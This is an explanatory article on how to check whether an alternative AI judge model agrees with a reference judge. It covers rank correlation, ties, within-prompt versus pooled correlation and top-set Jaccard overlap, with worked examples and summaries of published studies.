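# Checking an alternative AI judge against a reference judge: rank correlation, top-set overlap, Brier score and signed-rank tests

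## What is being compared when one AI judge is checked against another?

An AI judge is a language model used to evaluate material. It is given an item, such as an answer to a question, a conversation transcript or a forecast, and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score, a verdict or a probability. Researchers use judges where human grading would take too long or cost too much, and much of what they report about AI systems now depends on the judges' output. The choice of judge can therefore affect the results, so researchers compare judges to check whether a different model scoring the same items would have led them to the same conclusion.

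A judge's output can take several forms. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) prompted each of ten language models to judge responses in four ways: with a quality score from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", a yes or no whose probabilities they converted to a number between 0 and 1, and a preference between the response and a fixed comparison response. The form of the question affected the final results nearly as much as the choice of model did. In practice, a judge is a model together with its prompt and output format, and anyone who changes all three at once will not know which caused a difference.

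### Why a researcher wants another judge

Cost is the most common reason for checking an alternative judge against a reference judge. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid about $0.16 per proof for grading by Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, and $0.0016 for grading by GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers pay for grading again in each experiment, because the systems under study change while the judge has to stay fixed. A cheaper judge may not produce matching results, however. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), panels of five small models cost about 97% less than panels of five leading ones, but the two kinds of panel did not make equivalent decisions.

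Sometimes a researcher has to change judges because the old model is retired. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of retirement dates for its Claude models, requests to a retired model fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. On November 23, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, so a team halfway through scoring its transcripts with that model had two months to finish or find a replacement.

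Replacing an AI judge with a newer version from the same family can change which items rank highest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and between 37% and 59% of the top 30% changed. Part of this was noise, since rerunning the same version also changes the list, but in all three families switching versions changed it more than rerunning did. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the resulting doubt "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When results move after a change of judge, accuracy alone does not show whether the new model is more capable, has different biases, or had its output read differently by the software.

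The remaining reason is to check robustness, with no plan to replace the judge. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for test questions and used GPT-5-mini to label the results as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. They then repeated the labelling with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to see whether their findings depended on the judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) point out that without human labels, another judge is the only check a researcher has.

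### What serves as the reference

The *reference judge* is the one whose results the researcher uses as the standard, and the *alternative judge* is the one being tested as a replacement or a check. The reference judge isn't necessarily the better of the two, and it can be wrong. How much a comparison can establish depends on how strong the evidence is for the reference judge's results.

Human labels are the usual reference. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, with a third settling disputes where needed. The main judge matched their labels 92.67% of the time. Other human labels are less reliable. In Han and Kim's data, each comparison had one vote from one user of a public website, so when a judge disagreed with the vote, the judge might have been wrong or the voter might have had unusual preferences.

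Consulting a stronger model costs less than consulting people. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a strong one on 600 answers. For helpfulness, their scores correlated at 0.81, and the cheap judge's scores were 0.13 higher on average. These figures measure how closely the cheap judge matched the strong one, so where the cheap judge was right and the strong one wrong, the difference still counted against the cheap judge.

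That problem goes away if the truth about each item is available from another source. In *SLMJury* (2026), a program compares the final answer to a mathematics or multiple-choice question with the known solution, and the judge never sees the program's verdict. Here, an item's *outcome* means what is true of it (1 or 0), established independently of both judges. Using outcomes, a researcher can find that the alternative judge is better than the reference judge, which comparing the two judges only with each other cannot show. But many things people want judged, such as whether an essay persuades, have no outcome of this kind. Human labels can stand in for outcomes only where there is good reason to treat them as true.

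### The same items for both judges

Both judges have to score the same items, which gives *paired results* that can be compared item by item. Rankings can't be compared at all unless they order the same items. Averages can be compared without pairing, but less precisely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap on a single exam is better evidence that the second candidate is stronger. Wang is discussing AI systems that answer questions, but the same reasoning applies to judges. Some answers are so plainly faulty that any competent judge will mark them down, and pairing removes this shared variation from the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, which depends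 on the two sets of scores being positively correlated.

A judge can also fail to return a usable result. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of its 10,000 requests in Han and Kim's study, and three of the other judges refused none. Yang and colleagues ran their significance tests only on items for which both judges gave a readable verdict. This keeps the pairs intact, but it can make a judge look better than it is if it fails on the hard items, so the number of excluded items belongs in the write-up.

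### Agreement on items and agreement on systems

Researchers often care more about which AI system is best than about single answers. To get a *system ranking*, they average a judge's results for each system over many items and sort the systems by these averages. Two judges can produce similar rankings even when they often disagree on individual items.

Han and Kim measured agreement both on individual votes and on the ranking of systems. Their judges compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses from nine systems. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with the human votes was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. GPT-6 Luna did poorly on both, with a kappa of 0.05 and a ranking correlation of 0.22. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior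 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found much the same pattern in ratings of behaviour. Correlations between people's and judges' ratings of 300 single samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, and agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

If a judge's errors are spread evenly over the systems, averaging largely cancels them out. Gera and colleagues stress that a judge with few errors overall will still get the ranking wrong if those errors are concentrated in favour of one system. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation between system rankings even if the judge cannot separate the best contenders. Agreement on items therefore cannot substitute for agreement on system rankings, or vice versa. The four checks below work on items, so a study whose conclusion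 is a system ranking has to compare the rankings as well.

### Four questions and ten answers

"Do the judges agree?" is too loose a question to test. In the BenchBrowser check, the two judges' labels correlated at 0.63, so they broadly shared a view of which search results were more relevant. But GPT-5-mini called about 57% of the results relevant and Gemini about 49%. They were alike in ordering and unlike in strictness, and a single agreement figure would have hidden one or the other. It is better to ask four things separately:

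- Do the judges put the items in the same order? Spearman correlation compares their two rankings and runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
- Do they pick the same items for the top of the list? Jaccard overlap is the number of items in both judges' top sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
- Are their probabilities equally accurate? The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's probabilities and the outcomes, lower being better, and the check is the difference between the two judges' scores.
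- Does one judge's result differ from the other's consistently in one direction? The signed-rank test looks at which way the paired differences point and how they rank in size.

Only the Brier score requires outcomes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses it to compare a judge's probability with the true label. Two judges can easily match on some of the four measures and differ on others. Suppose an alternative judge gave every item a probability exactly 0.05 below the reference judge's. The order and the top set would be identical and the signed-rank test would detect the shift, while the alternative judge's Brier score could be higher or lower than the reference judge's, depending on which judge was closer to the true labels.

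The table below shows invented data. For each of ten answers, both judges give a probability that it contains an error, and a later verification establishes whether it does. An outcome of 1 means the answer contains an error.

| Answer | Reference judge | Alternative judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
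| E | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| G | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |
| H | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 |
| I | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| J | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The judges differ most on D, a sound answer that the reference judge rated as probably faulty. Both gave H a low probability, and H did contain an error. The alternative judge gave a lower probability than the reference judge for five answers and a higher one for the other five.

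### The statistical ideas

A researcher usually wants to use these ten answers as a sample, to learn how the two judges would compare on other answers of the same sort. Another ten would have given somewhat different numbers, so statistical methods are used to assess how far chance in the sampling could explain the results.

A *null hypothesis* is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no difference. Here it could be that the alternative judge's probability is as likely to fall below the reference judge's as above it. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the alternative judge had come out lower on nine of the ten answers, the p-value would be the probability of getting nine or more heads from ten fair coins, which is 11/1024, or about 0.011. Most researchers would then reject the null hypothesis,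 because the p-value is below the customary threshold of 0.05. The actual split was five and five, which gives a p-value of 0.62 and no reason to reject the null hypothesis.

The p-value of 0.011 is not the probability that the judges are the same. Nor does the p-value of 0.62 show that they are, because a small sample can produce a large p-value even when a real difference exists. Tests meant to justify a replacement, such as the test for replacing human annotators in *AltRA-Test* (2026), therefore have to be framed differently.

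The coin calculation was a *one-sided test* because it counted only results in which the alternative judge came out lower. A two-sided test would also count results in which it came out higher on nine or more answers, which doubles the p-value to about 0.021. A one-sided test suits a researcher who cares about only one direction, such as whether a cheaper judge is worse. The researcher must choose the direction before looking at the data, because choosing it afterwards halves the p-value without any new evidence.

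A *confidence interval* gives a range rather than a yes-or-no answer. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. When Grayzel compared the cheap judge GPT-OSS-120B with Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 2 percentage points more often, with a 90% interval from 2 points less often to 6 points more often. The data are therefore consistent with GPT-OSS-120B being slightly worse, equal or somewhat better, but not with it being ten points worse.

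The *bootstrap* estimates such an interval by computer, with few assumptions about the shape of the data. In the table, the alternative judge's probabilities average 0.025 lower than the reference judge's. To see how stable that difference is, the researcher draws ten answers at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn answer keeps both of its probabilities. The researcher computes the average difference for this new set, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Here that range is roughly -0.12 to +0.07, which includes zero. If each judge had scored a different set of ten answers, with the same spread of probabilities, the interval would have been nearly three times as wide, from about -0.28 to +0.23.

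The researcher has to draw units that vary independently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, consider judges that grade each item on several criteria, where one misreading can spoil all the grades for that item. Drawing single grades would then make the interval too narrow, so they advise drawing whole items. Grayzel's 200 proofs were attempts at only 30 problems, which raised the same difficulty. Grayzel therefore repeated the comparisons by drawing whole problems, and still found the cheap judge no worse.

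## Do the two judges put the items in the same order?

Some decisions depend only on the order of the items. A team that reads the twenty most suspicious transcripts, or keeps the best of four draft answers, needs the alternative judge to put the items in roughly the same order as the reference judge. Spearman correlation measures how closely the two orders match.

### Ranks in place of scores

Spearman correlation builds on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To compute a Pearson correlation, a researcher subtracts each judge's average from that judge's scores, multiplies the two judges' differences for each item, and adds up the products. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences keeps the result between -1 and 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, where the item a judge scores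 highest gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. With ranks, a researcher can compare a judge that scores from 1 to 5 with one that gives probabilities.

If neither judge gives two items the same score, a shortcut leads to the same answer:

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here ρ (rho) is the Spearman correlation, n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and Σ means the sum over all items. For the ten answers in the example, the ranks are:

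| Answer | Reference rank | Alternative rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | -2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 6 | -2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 9 | -2 | 4 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 9 | 10 | -1 | 1 |
| J | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 24, so the correlation is 1 - (6 × 24)/(10 × 99) = 1 - 144/990 = 0.855. Two random orders of ten items would give a sum of 165 on average, and two opposite orders would give 330. The shortcut formula is 1 minus the ratio of the observed sum to the average for random orders, so unrelated orders give values near 0 and opposite orders give -1. Ten answers are too few to estimate the true correlation precisely.

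*Kendall's tau*, the main alternative to Spearman correlation, compares how the judges order each pair of items. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The two judges put 38 of them in the same order and seven in opposite orders (B and C, for instance), so tau is (38 - 7)/45 = 0.69. Tau is easier to interpret than Spearman correlation because it follows from the share of pairs on which the judges agree, here 84%. Spearman correlation squares the rank differences, so a single item that the judges rank very differently has more effect on it than on tau. The two coefficients usually lead to similar conclusions, but tau tends to be smaller, so a threshold meant for one doesn't suit the other.

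### Ties

Judges often give several items the same score, even on a fine scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 different values.

Tied items usually each get the average of the places they occupy. Suppose the alternative judge could answer only "high" (above two thirds), "medium" or "low" (below one third). A, B, C and E would all be high and occupy places 1 to 4, so each would get a rank of 2.5. The two medium items, D and F, would each get 5.5, and the four low items would each get 8.5. With ties, the shortcut formula is no longer exact, so the researcher has to compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks in full.

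The correlation rises to 0.895 because the alternative judge no longer places B below C and E. If the reference judge had to use the same three labels, the correlation would fall to 0.80, since D would then be high for one judge and medium for the other. The shortcut would wrongly give 0.83. These differences come only from rounding, since the judges' probabilities are the same in all three cases.

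In larger datasets, coarse scores tend to lower the correlation. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged one to ten runs of the same judge, since averaging more runs allows more distinct scores. Spearman correlation with human ratings rose as the scores became finer. Kendall's tau-b, which adjusts for ties, hardly changed.

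Tau-b gives no credit for correctly predicting that two items are equally good, which is a weakness when ties are meaningful. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives an example with two automatic metrics, one of which gets the relation wrong for one pair out of 15 and the other for six. The versions of tau then in use scored the first metric about equal to the second or worse, because they gave no credit for correct ties. A judge is right to call two flawless answers equal, so a researcher who cares about such cases should count correct ties separately. The write-up should report the share of tied pairs either way.

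### Same order, different scores

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the items, so rescaling a judge's probabilities without changing their order does not affect it. If an alternative judge halved all the reference judge's probabilities, the correlation would be exactly 1. But a team that sends every answer with a probability above 0.5 for correction would send five answers using the reference judge's probabilities and none using the alternative judge's.

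Medical researchers face the same problem when a hospital wants to replace one instrument with another and the true values are unknown. Bland and Altman (1986) discuss this in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The Pearson correlation was 0.94, yet the meters differed by up to 80 litres per minute on readings that mostly fell between 250 and 650, a difference they considered unacceptable for clinical use.

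They give several reasons why the correlation was so uninformative. Points on any rising straight line correlate perfectly, but two instruments agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. The correlation also depends on how varied the subjects are: it was 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above, both lower than for everyone together. A significance test doesn't help, because it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated. Likewise, a p-value below 0.001 for the correlation between two competent AI judges is almost no evidence that one can replace the other.

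Bland and Altman recommend looking at the differences directly. The average difference plus and minus two standard deviations gives the *limits of agreement*, which should contain about 95% of the differences if they follow a bell curve. In the ten-answer example, the average difference is -0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.157, so the alternative judge's probability for a new answer could be from about 0.34 below the reference judge's to 0.29 above it. How large a difference is acceptable depends on the use, and Bland and Altman advise deciding this in advance.

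*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models with both kinds of check. Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a known correct answer. The first check required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 models passed. The second used Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.801. A model passed if its kappa with the experts was no more than one standard deviation below that average, and 27 of the 36 did.

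Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. They are right in principle, but their data are weak evidence for it. The nine models that failed the second check were exactly the nine with the lowest correlations, from 0.800 to 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 models without kappa. The paper's example of a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45 is hypothetical. Their judges all had a correct answer to compare against and a short scoring scale, which probably left little room to be consistently harsh. On a vaguer task, such as rating how persuasive an essay is, the two checks could easily give different results. The pass mark is also uncertain, since the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts.

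### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many judges return only a yes or a no. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that on these binary verdicts, the Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi coefficient and Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Papers on such judges sometimes report them together as though each supported the others.

In the example, suppose each judge calls an answer faulty when it gives a probability of fault above 0.5. The reference judge then flags A to E, and the alternative judge flags A, B, C and E. They agree on flagging four answers and on not flagging five, and only the reference judge flags D. Phi, also called the Matthews coefficient, is the Pearson correlation when every score is 0 or 1. Here it equals (4 × 5 - 1 × 0)/√(5 × 5 × 4 × 6), or 0.82.

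For Spearman correlation, all the noes share one average rank and all the yeses share another. Counting from the lowest, these ranks are 3 and 8 for the reference judge and 3.5 and 8.5 for the alternative judge. Ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, and shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change Pearson correlation, so the Spearman correlation equals the Pearson correlation of the original 0s and 1s.

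Kendall's tau-b compares the judges' verdicts on pairs of answers. A pair counts as an agreement when both judges flag the same answer and neither flags the other, which happens in 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. It counts as a disagreement when each judge flags only one answer and their choices differ, which never happens here. The reference judge gives the two answers different verdicts in 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and the alternative judge does so in 4 × 6 = 24. Tau-b is agreements minus disagreements, divided by √(25 × 24). This gives 20/√(25 × 24), the same fraction as phi.

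Comparing Cohen's kappa with phi shows whether the judges differ in strictness. Kappa equals phi when both judges flag the same number of answers and is closer to zero otherwise. In the example, kappa is 0.80, slightly below phi, because the reference judge flagged five answers and the alternative judge flagged four. The reader needs the four counts to see which judge is stricter, because both coefficients stay the same if the judges trade places.

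For binary verdicts, Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting one of the five equivalent coefficients, together with accuracy, kappa and the counts. If one judge gives every item the same verdict, the correlation is undefined, and they recommend marking it as not available rather than zero.

If a third verdict such as "cannot assess" is placed between no and yes, Spearman and Pearson correlation are generally no longer equal, because the three average ranks are evenly spaced only when there are as many yeses as noes. Researchers may drop items with this verdict, count them as noes or keep them as a third category. Dropping them measures agreement only on items where both judges gave a yes or no. Counting them as noes hides whether a judge was unsure or found a fault. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore want every figure to be reported with the method used and how often each judge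 abstained.

### Items from many prompts

Researchers usually collect several answers to each of many prompts, so they have to decide whether to calculate one correlation across all the answers. That decision can matter more than the choice of coefficient. When Gao and colleagues ranked 32 automatic metrics by their correlation with human ratings, the ranking changed more with how they grouped the items than with whether they used Pearson, Spearman or Kendall.

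Suppose answers A to E in the example came from a hard question and F to J from an easy one. The Spearman correlation between the judges is 0.50 within each group. It rises to 0.855 for all ten answers because both judges mostly place the first group above the second. This is another example of Bland and Altman's point about varied subjects. The pooled correlation includes the judges' agreement about which question is hard, which doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

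*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an extreme example from machine translation. It compares 26 metrics with human scores for translations from English to German. One metric, included as a control, saw only the English text, not the translation. It gave every translation of a text the same score, so it could not tell good translations of that text from bad ones. Its pooled Pearson correlation with the human scores was still 0.262, against 0.149 for BLEU, a long-established metric that compares a translation's wording with a human translation. Within each text, the correlation was 0.000 for the control and 0.196 for BLEU. The control had learned to predict which texts are hard to translate, and this raised its pooled correlation.

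Landesberg measured how much the same effect worsens a judge's choice of answer. The main dataset had 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four comparable responses to each prompt. Every response came with a reference score between 0 and 1. GPT-5 scored each response separately, and the highest-scoring one was chosen, with ties broken at random.

The Pearson correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 when pooled across prompts. Within prompts it was 0.27, which Landesberg calculated by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores before correlating them. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs.

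Landesberg measures a judge's practical value by its *recovery*, the improvement over a random choice as a share of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. If four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice yields 0.74 on average and a perfect one yields 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score recovers nothing. Over the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible improvement. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

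The pooled correlation was much higher because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference). Those shares imply that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. If GPT-5 had given every response to a prompt the same score, that prompt's average, it would have been useless for choosing between them, but the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.48.

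Landesberg repeated the comparison with other judges. The first five rows below use 500 of the prompts and the same reference scores. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, supplied the reference scores for the last two rows, so those rows come closest to checking an alternative judge against a reference judge.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
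| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini, against GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, against GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 2% |

GPT-5-mini costs a seventh as much as GPT-5.2 and had a pooled correlation of 0.84, but it recovered only about half of the possible gain when choosing among responses to one prompt. GPT-4.1-nano did far worse at this than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their correlations within prompts were similar. The samples and reference scores differ, but a gap that large is a reason to measure the recovered gain directly when a judge will be used to select responses.

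Easy comparisons inflate the figures further. Landesberg had left out a deliberately bad response to each prompt in the main dataset. Including these responses raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the comparable responses. A check should use items about as similar as the ones the judge will need to tell apart.

### Asking for comparisons

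Ties were part of GPT-5's problem, and the obvious remedy is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery, now for a choice between two responses, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied but the reference scores had not. GPT-5 now chose a winner in almost all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that did not show up in its scores. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response, which inflate both figures.

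The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter test with four responses, in which the judge compared every response with every other. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 40 prompts can't be typical of the main study, where GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Still, comparisons don't always help, and a team should test them on the number of responses it plans to choose from.

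Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. Two or more responses tied for GPT-5's top score on 99% of 500 prompts. Averaging five runs cut that to 29%, but GPT-5 picked the best response only slightly more often, 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. Landesberg also tried an order-preserving rescaling of five judges' scores. It raised their pooled Pearson correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged, because the order within each prompt stayed almost the same.

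### When the pooled figure is the right one

Pooling is right when the decision covers many prompts. If a team ranks 10,000 transcripts in a single list and reads the worst, it wants the judge to find differences between prompts too. A judge that correctly rates every transcript from a dangerous prompt as more alarming should get a higher pooled correlation for doing so.

Landesberg also considers pooled figures often appropriate for comparing whole AI systems, which seems too generous. When every system answers the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all their averages, so the judges' agreement about which prompts are hard doesn't help rank the systems.

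Pooling also has a small statistical advantage. Gao and colleagues split their data in half many times, ranked the 32 metrics on each half, and found that pooled correlations gave the most consistent rankings. For Spearman correlation, the average Kendall's tau between the two halves was 0.77 with pooling and 0.74 when they computed a coefficient for each input and averaged the coefficients. But consistency doesn't show that the rankings are valid, because a metric that ignores the translation would get the same undeserved credit in both halves.

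Correlations within small groups are unstable, however. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compute Spearman correlation and tau-b within each query and average over the queries. One of their datasets has 164 literature surveys on 41 topics, or four per topic. With four items, swapping two neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.8, so only the average over topics is informative. Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers in small groups. Dilanni and Deutsch describe a text whose translations are perfect except for one trivial error, which becomes an extreme outlier because nothing else varies. They therefore take the differences between translations of the same text and correlate the differences from all texts together. This keeps the comparisons within texts but uses the whole dataset to judge what counts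 as a large difference. On this measure, the control that saw only the English text scored zero.

### A published check with a second judge

In the BenchBrowser check, GPT-5-mini's and Gemini's relevance labels have a Spearman correlation of 0.63 over all the search results together. Diddee and colleagues also report the correlation separately for four kinds of search query, and all four values are lower, ranging from 0.549 to 0.613. Pooling the queries would produce this pattern if some kinds return more relevant results than others and both judges' labels reflect the difference.

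Diddee and colleagues mainly wanted to compare search methods, and they did this using the share of results that a judge accepted as at least partially relevant. The two judges' shares correlated at 0.795 over the top 20 results for each query and at 0.700 over the top 10. Averaging cancels some of the noise that limits how high a correlation between single labels can go. These higher figures are good support for the claim that the comparison doesn't depend heavily on the judge.

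The item-level figure supports a weaker conclusion. There are only three labels and GPT-5-mini is the more lenient judge, so many individual labels must differ. Even the figures for each kind of query combine many queries, so they don't show whether the judges would order the results of a single search the same way.

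## Do they pick the same items for the top of the list?

If a team has time to read only 50 of 5,000 transcripts, it doesn't matter how a judge orders the other 4,950. The same is true for an editor who shortlists papers or a developer who keeps the best tenth of a dataset for training. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that most uses of AI judges need only the best few items. Spearman correlation gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, so a researcher who will act on a selection should compare the items each judge selects.

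### Jaccard overlap

A judge's *top set* is the k items it scores highest. *Jaccard overlap*, written J, is the number of items in both judges' top sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. In the ten-answer example with k = 3, the reference judge's top set is A, B and C, and the alternative judge's is A, C and E. The two sets share two answers, and four appear in at least one set, so J = 2/4 = 0.5.

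It is easy to misread this as meaning that the judges share half their choices. They share two out of three. The *shared fraction*, o, is the number of shared items divided by k, here 0.67. If two sets of k items share ok of them, 2k - ok items appear in at least one set, which gives

J = ok / (2k - ok) = o / (2 - o)

and, in the other direction, o = 2J / (1 + J). J is lower than o except when both are 0 or 1. Papers use the word "overlap" for both, so a write-up should say which one it reports.

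### How much overlap chance produces

Two judges with nothing in common would still share some choices. Suppose the alternative judge picked three of the ten answers at random. There are 120 possible sets of three. To share exactly two answers with the reference judge, a set must contain two of the reference judge's three (3 ways) and one of the other seven (7 ways), so 21 of the 120 sets do. In general, the probability of sharing s items is

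C(k, s) × C(n - k, k - s) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of items and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this the *hypergeometric distribution*. For ten items and k = 3, it gives:

| Answers shared | J | Sets out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 63 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

J can take only these four values, and its average under random choice is 0.20. A value of 0.5 or more occurs in 22 of the 120 cases, or 18%. The observed 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the judges' top choices are related, even though the Spearman correlation for the same data is high, at 0.855.

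The overlap expected by chance depends on how much of the list the top set covers. Two top sets of k items chosen at random from a list of n share k/n of their items on average, so for the top tenth of a long list o is about 0.1 and J about 0.05. For the top half, J is about 0.33. A J of 0.3 would therefore be far above chance for the top tenth but slightly below chance for the top half.

To remove this dependence, a researcher can compute (o - k/n) / (1 - k/n), which is 0 on average for random choice and 1 for identical sets. This equals Cohen's kappa when each judge labels every item as in or out of the top set. In the example it is (0.67 - 0.30)/0.70, or 0.52.

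Beating chance is a low standard for a replacement judge. A stricter one is the overlap between two runs of the reference judge on the same items. Zhang and Yang found that just rerunning a judge changed its top 30%. An alternative judge can hardly be expected to match the reference judge better than the reference judge matches itself.

### What a given correlation implies

Gardner and Neufeld (2013), in *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, calculated the probability that someone in the top tenth on one measure is also in the top tenth on another. They assumed the two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Their probabilities are shared fractions, and the last column converts them to J.

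| Correlation | Shared fraction of the top tenth | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

If two judges' scores correlate at 0.90, about three in ten of the items in one judge's top tenth would thus be missing from the other's. Under the same assumption, the correlation would have to be about 0.99 for the judges to share nine tenths of their top tenth. These are Pearson correlations, but in this model the Spearman correlation is never more than 0.02 lower.

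The overlap is so low because an item in one judge's top tenth is often there partly because of that judge's own errors or tastes. The other judge doesn't share these, so it tends to rank the item somewhat lower. With a larger top set, a smaller share of the selected items is close enough to the cut-off for this to matter. At a correlation of 0.50, Gardner and Neufeld's figures give a shared fraction of 0.32 for the top tenth, 0.44 for the top fifth, 0.52 for the top 30% and 0.67 for the top half. Part of that rise is due to chance, but the chance-corrected values also rise, from 0.25 to 0.33.

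Personnel psychologists have made the same calculation since 1939, when Taylor and Russell published tables of the proportion of selected applicants who would succeed in a job. If "success" means being in the reference judge's top set, and the two top sets are the same size, that proportion is the shared fraction. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a software guide, advises treating the normal distribution as an assumption and testing other possibilities if the data are skewed or truncated. Skewed scores alone would not change the overlap between two judges, because stretching a scale doesn't reorder the items. The more serious risk is that agreement varies along the scale. If the judges agreed about which transcripts are alarming but ordered the harmless ones almost at random, their top sets would overlap more than the table predicts. If they agreed about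 everything except the top few, the sets would overlap less. The table is useful for planning, but it can't replace counting the shared items.

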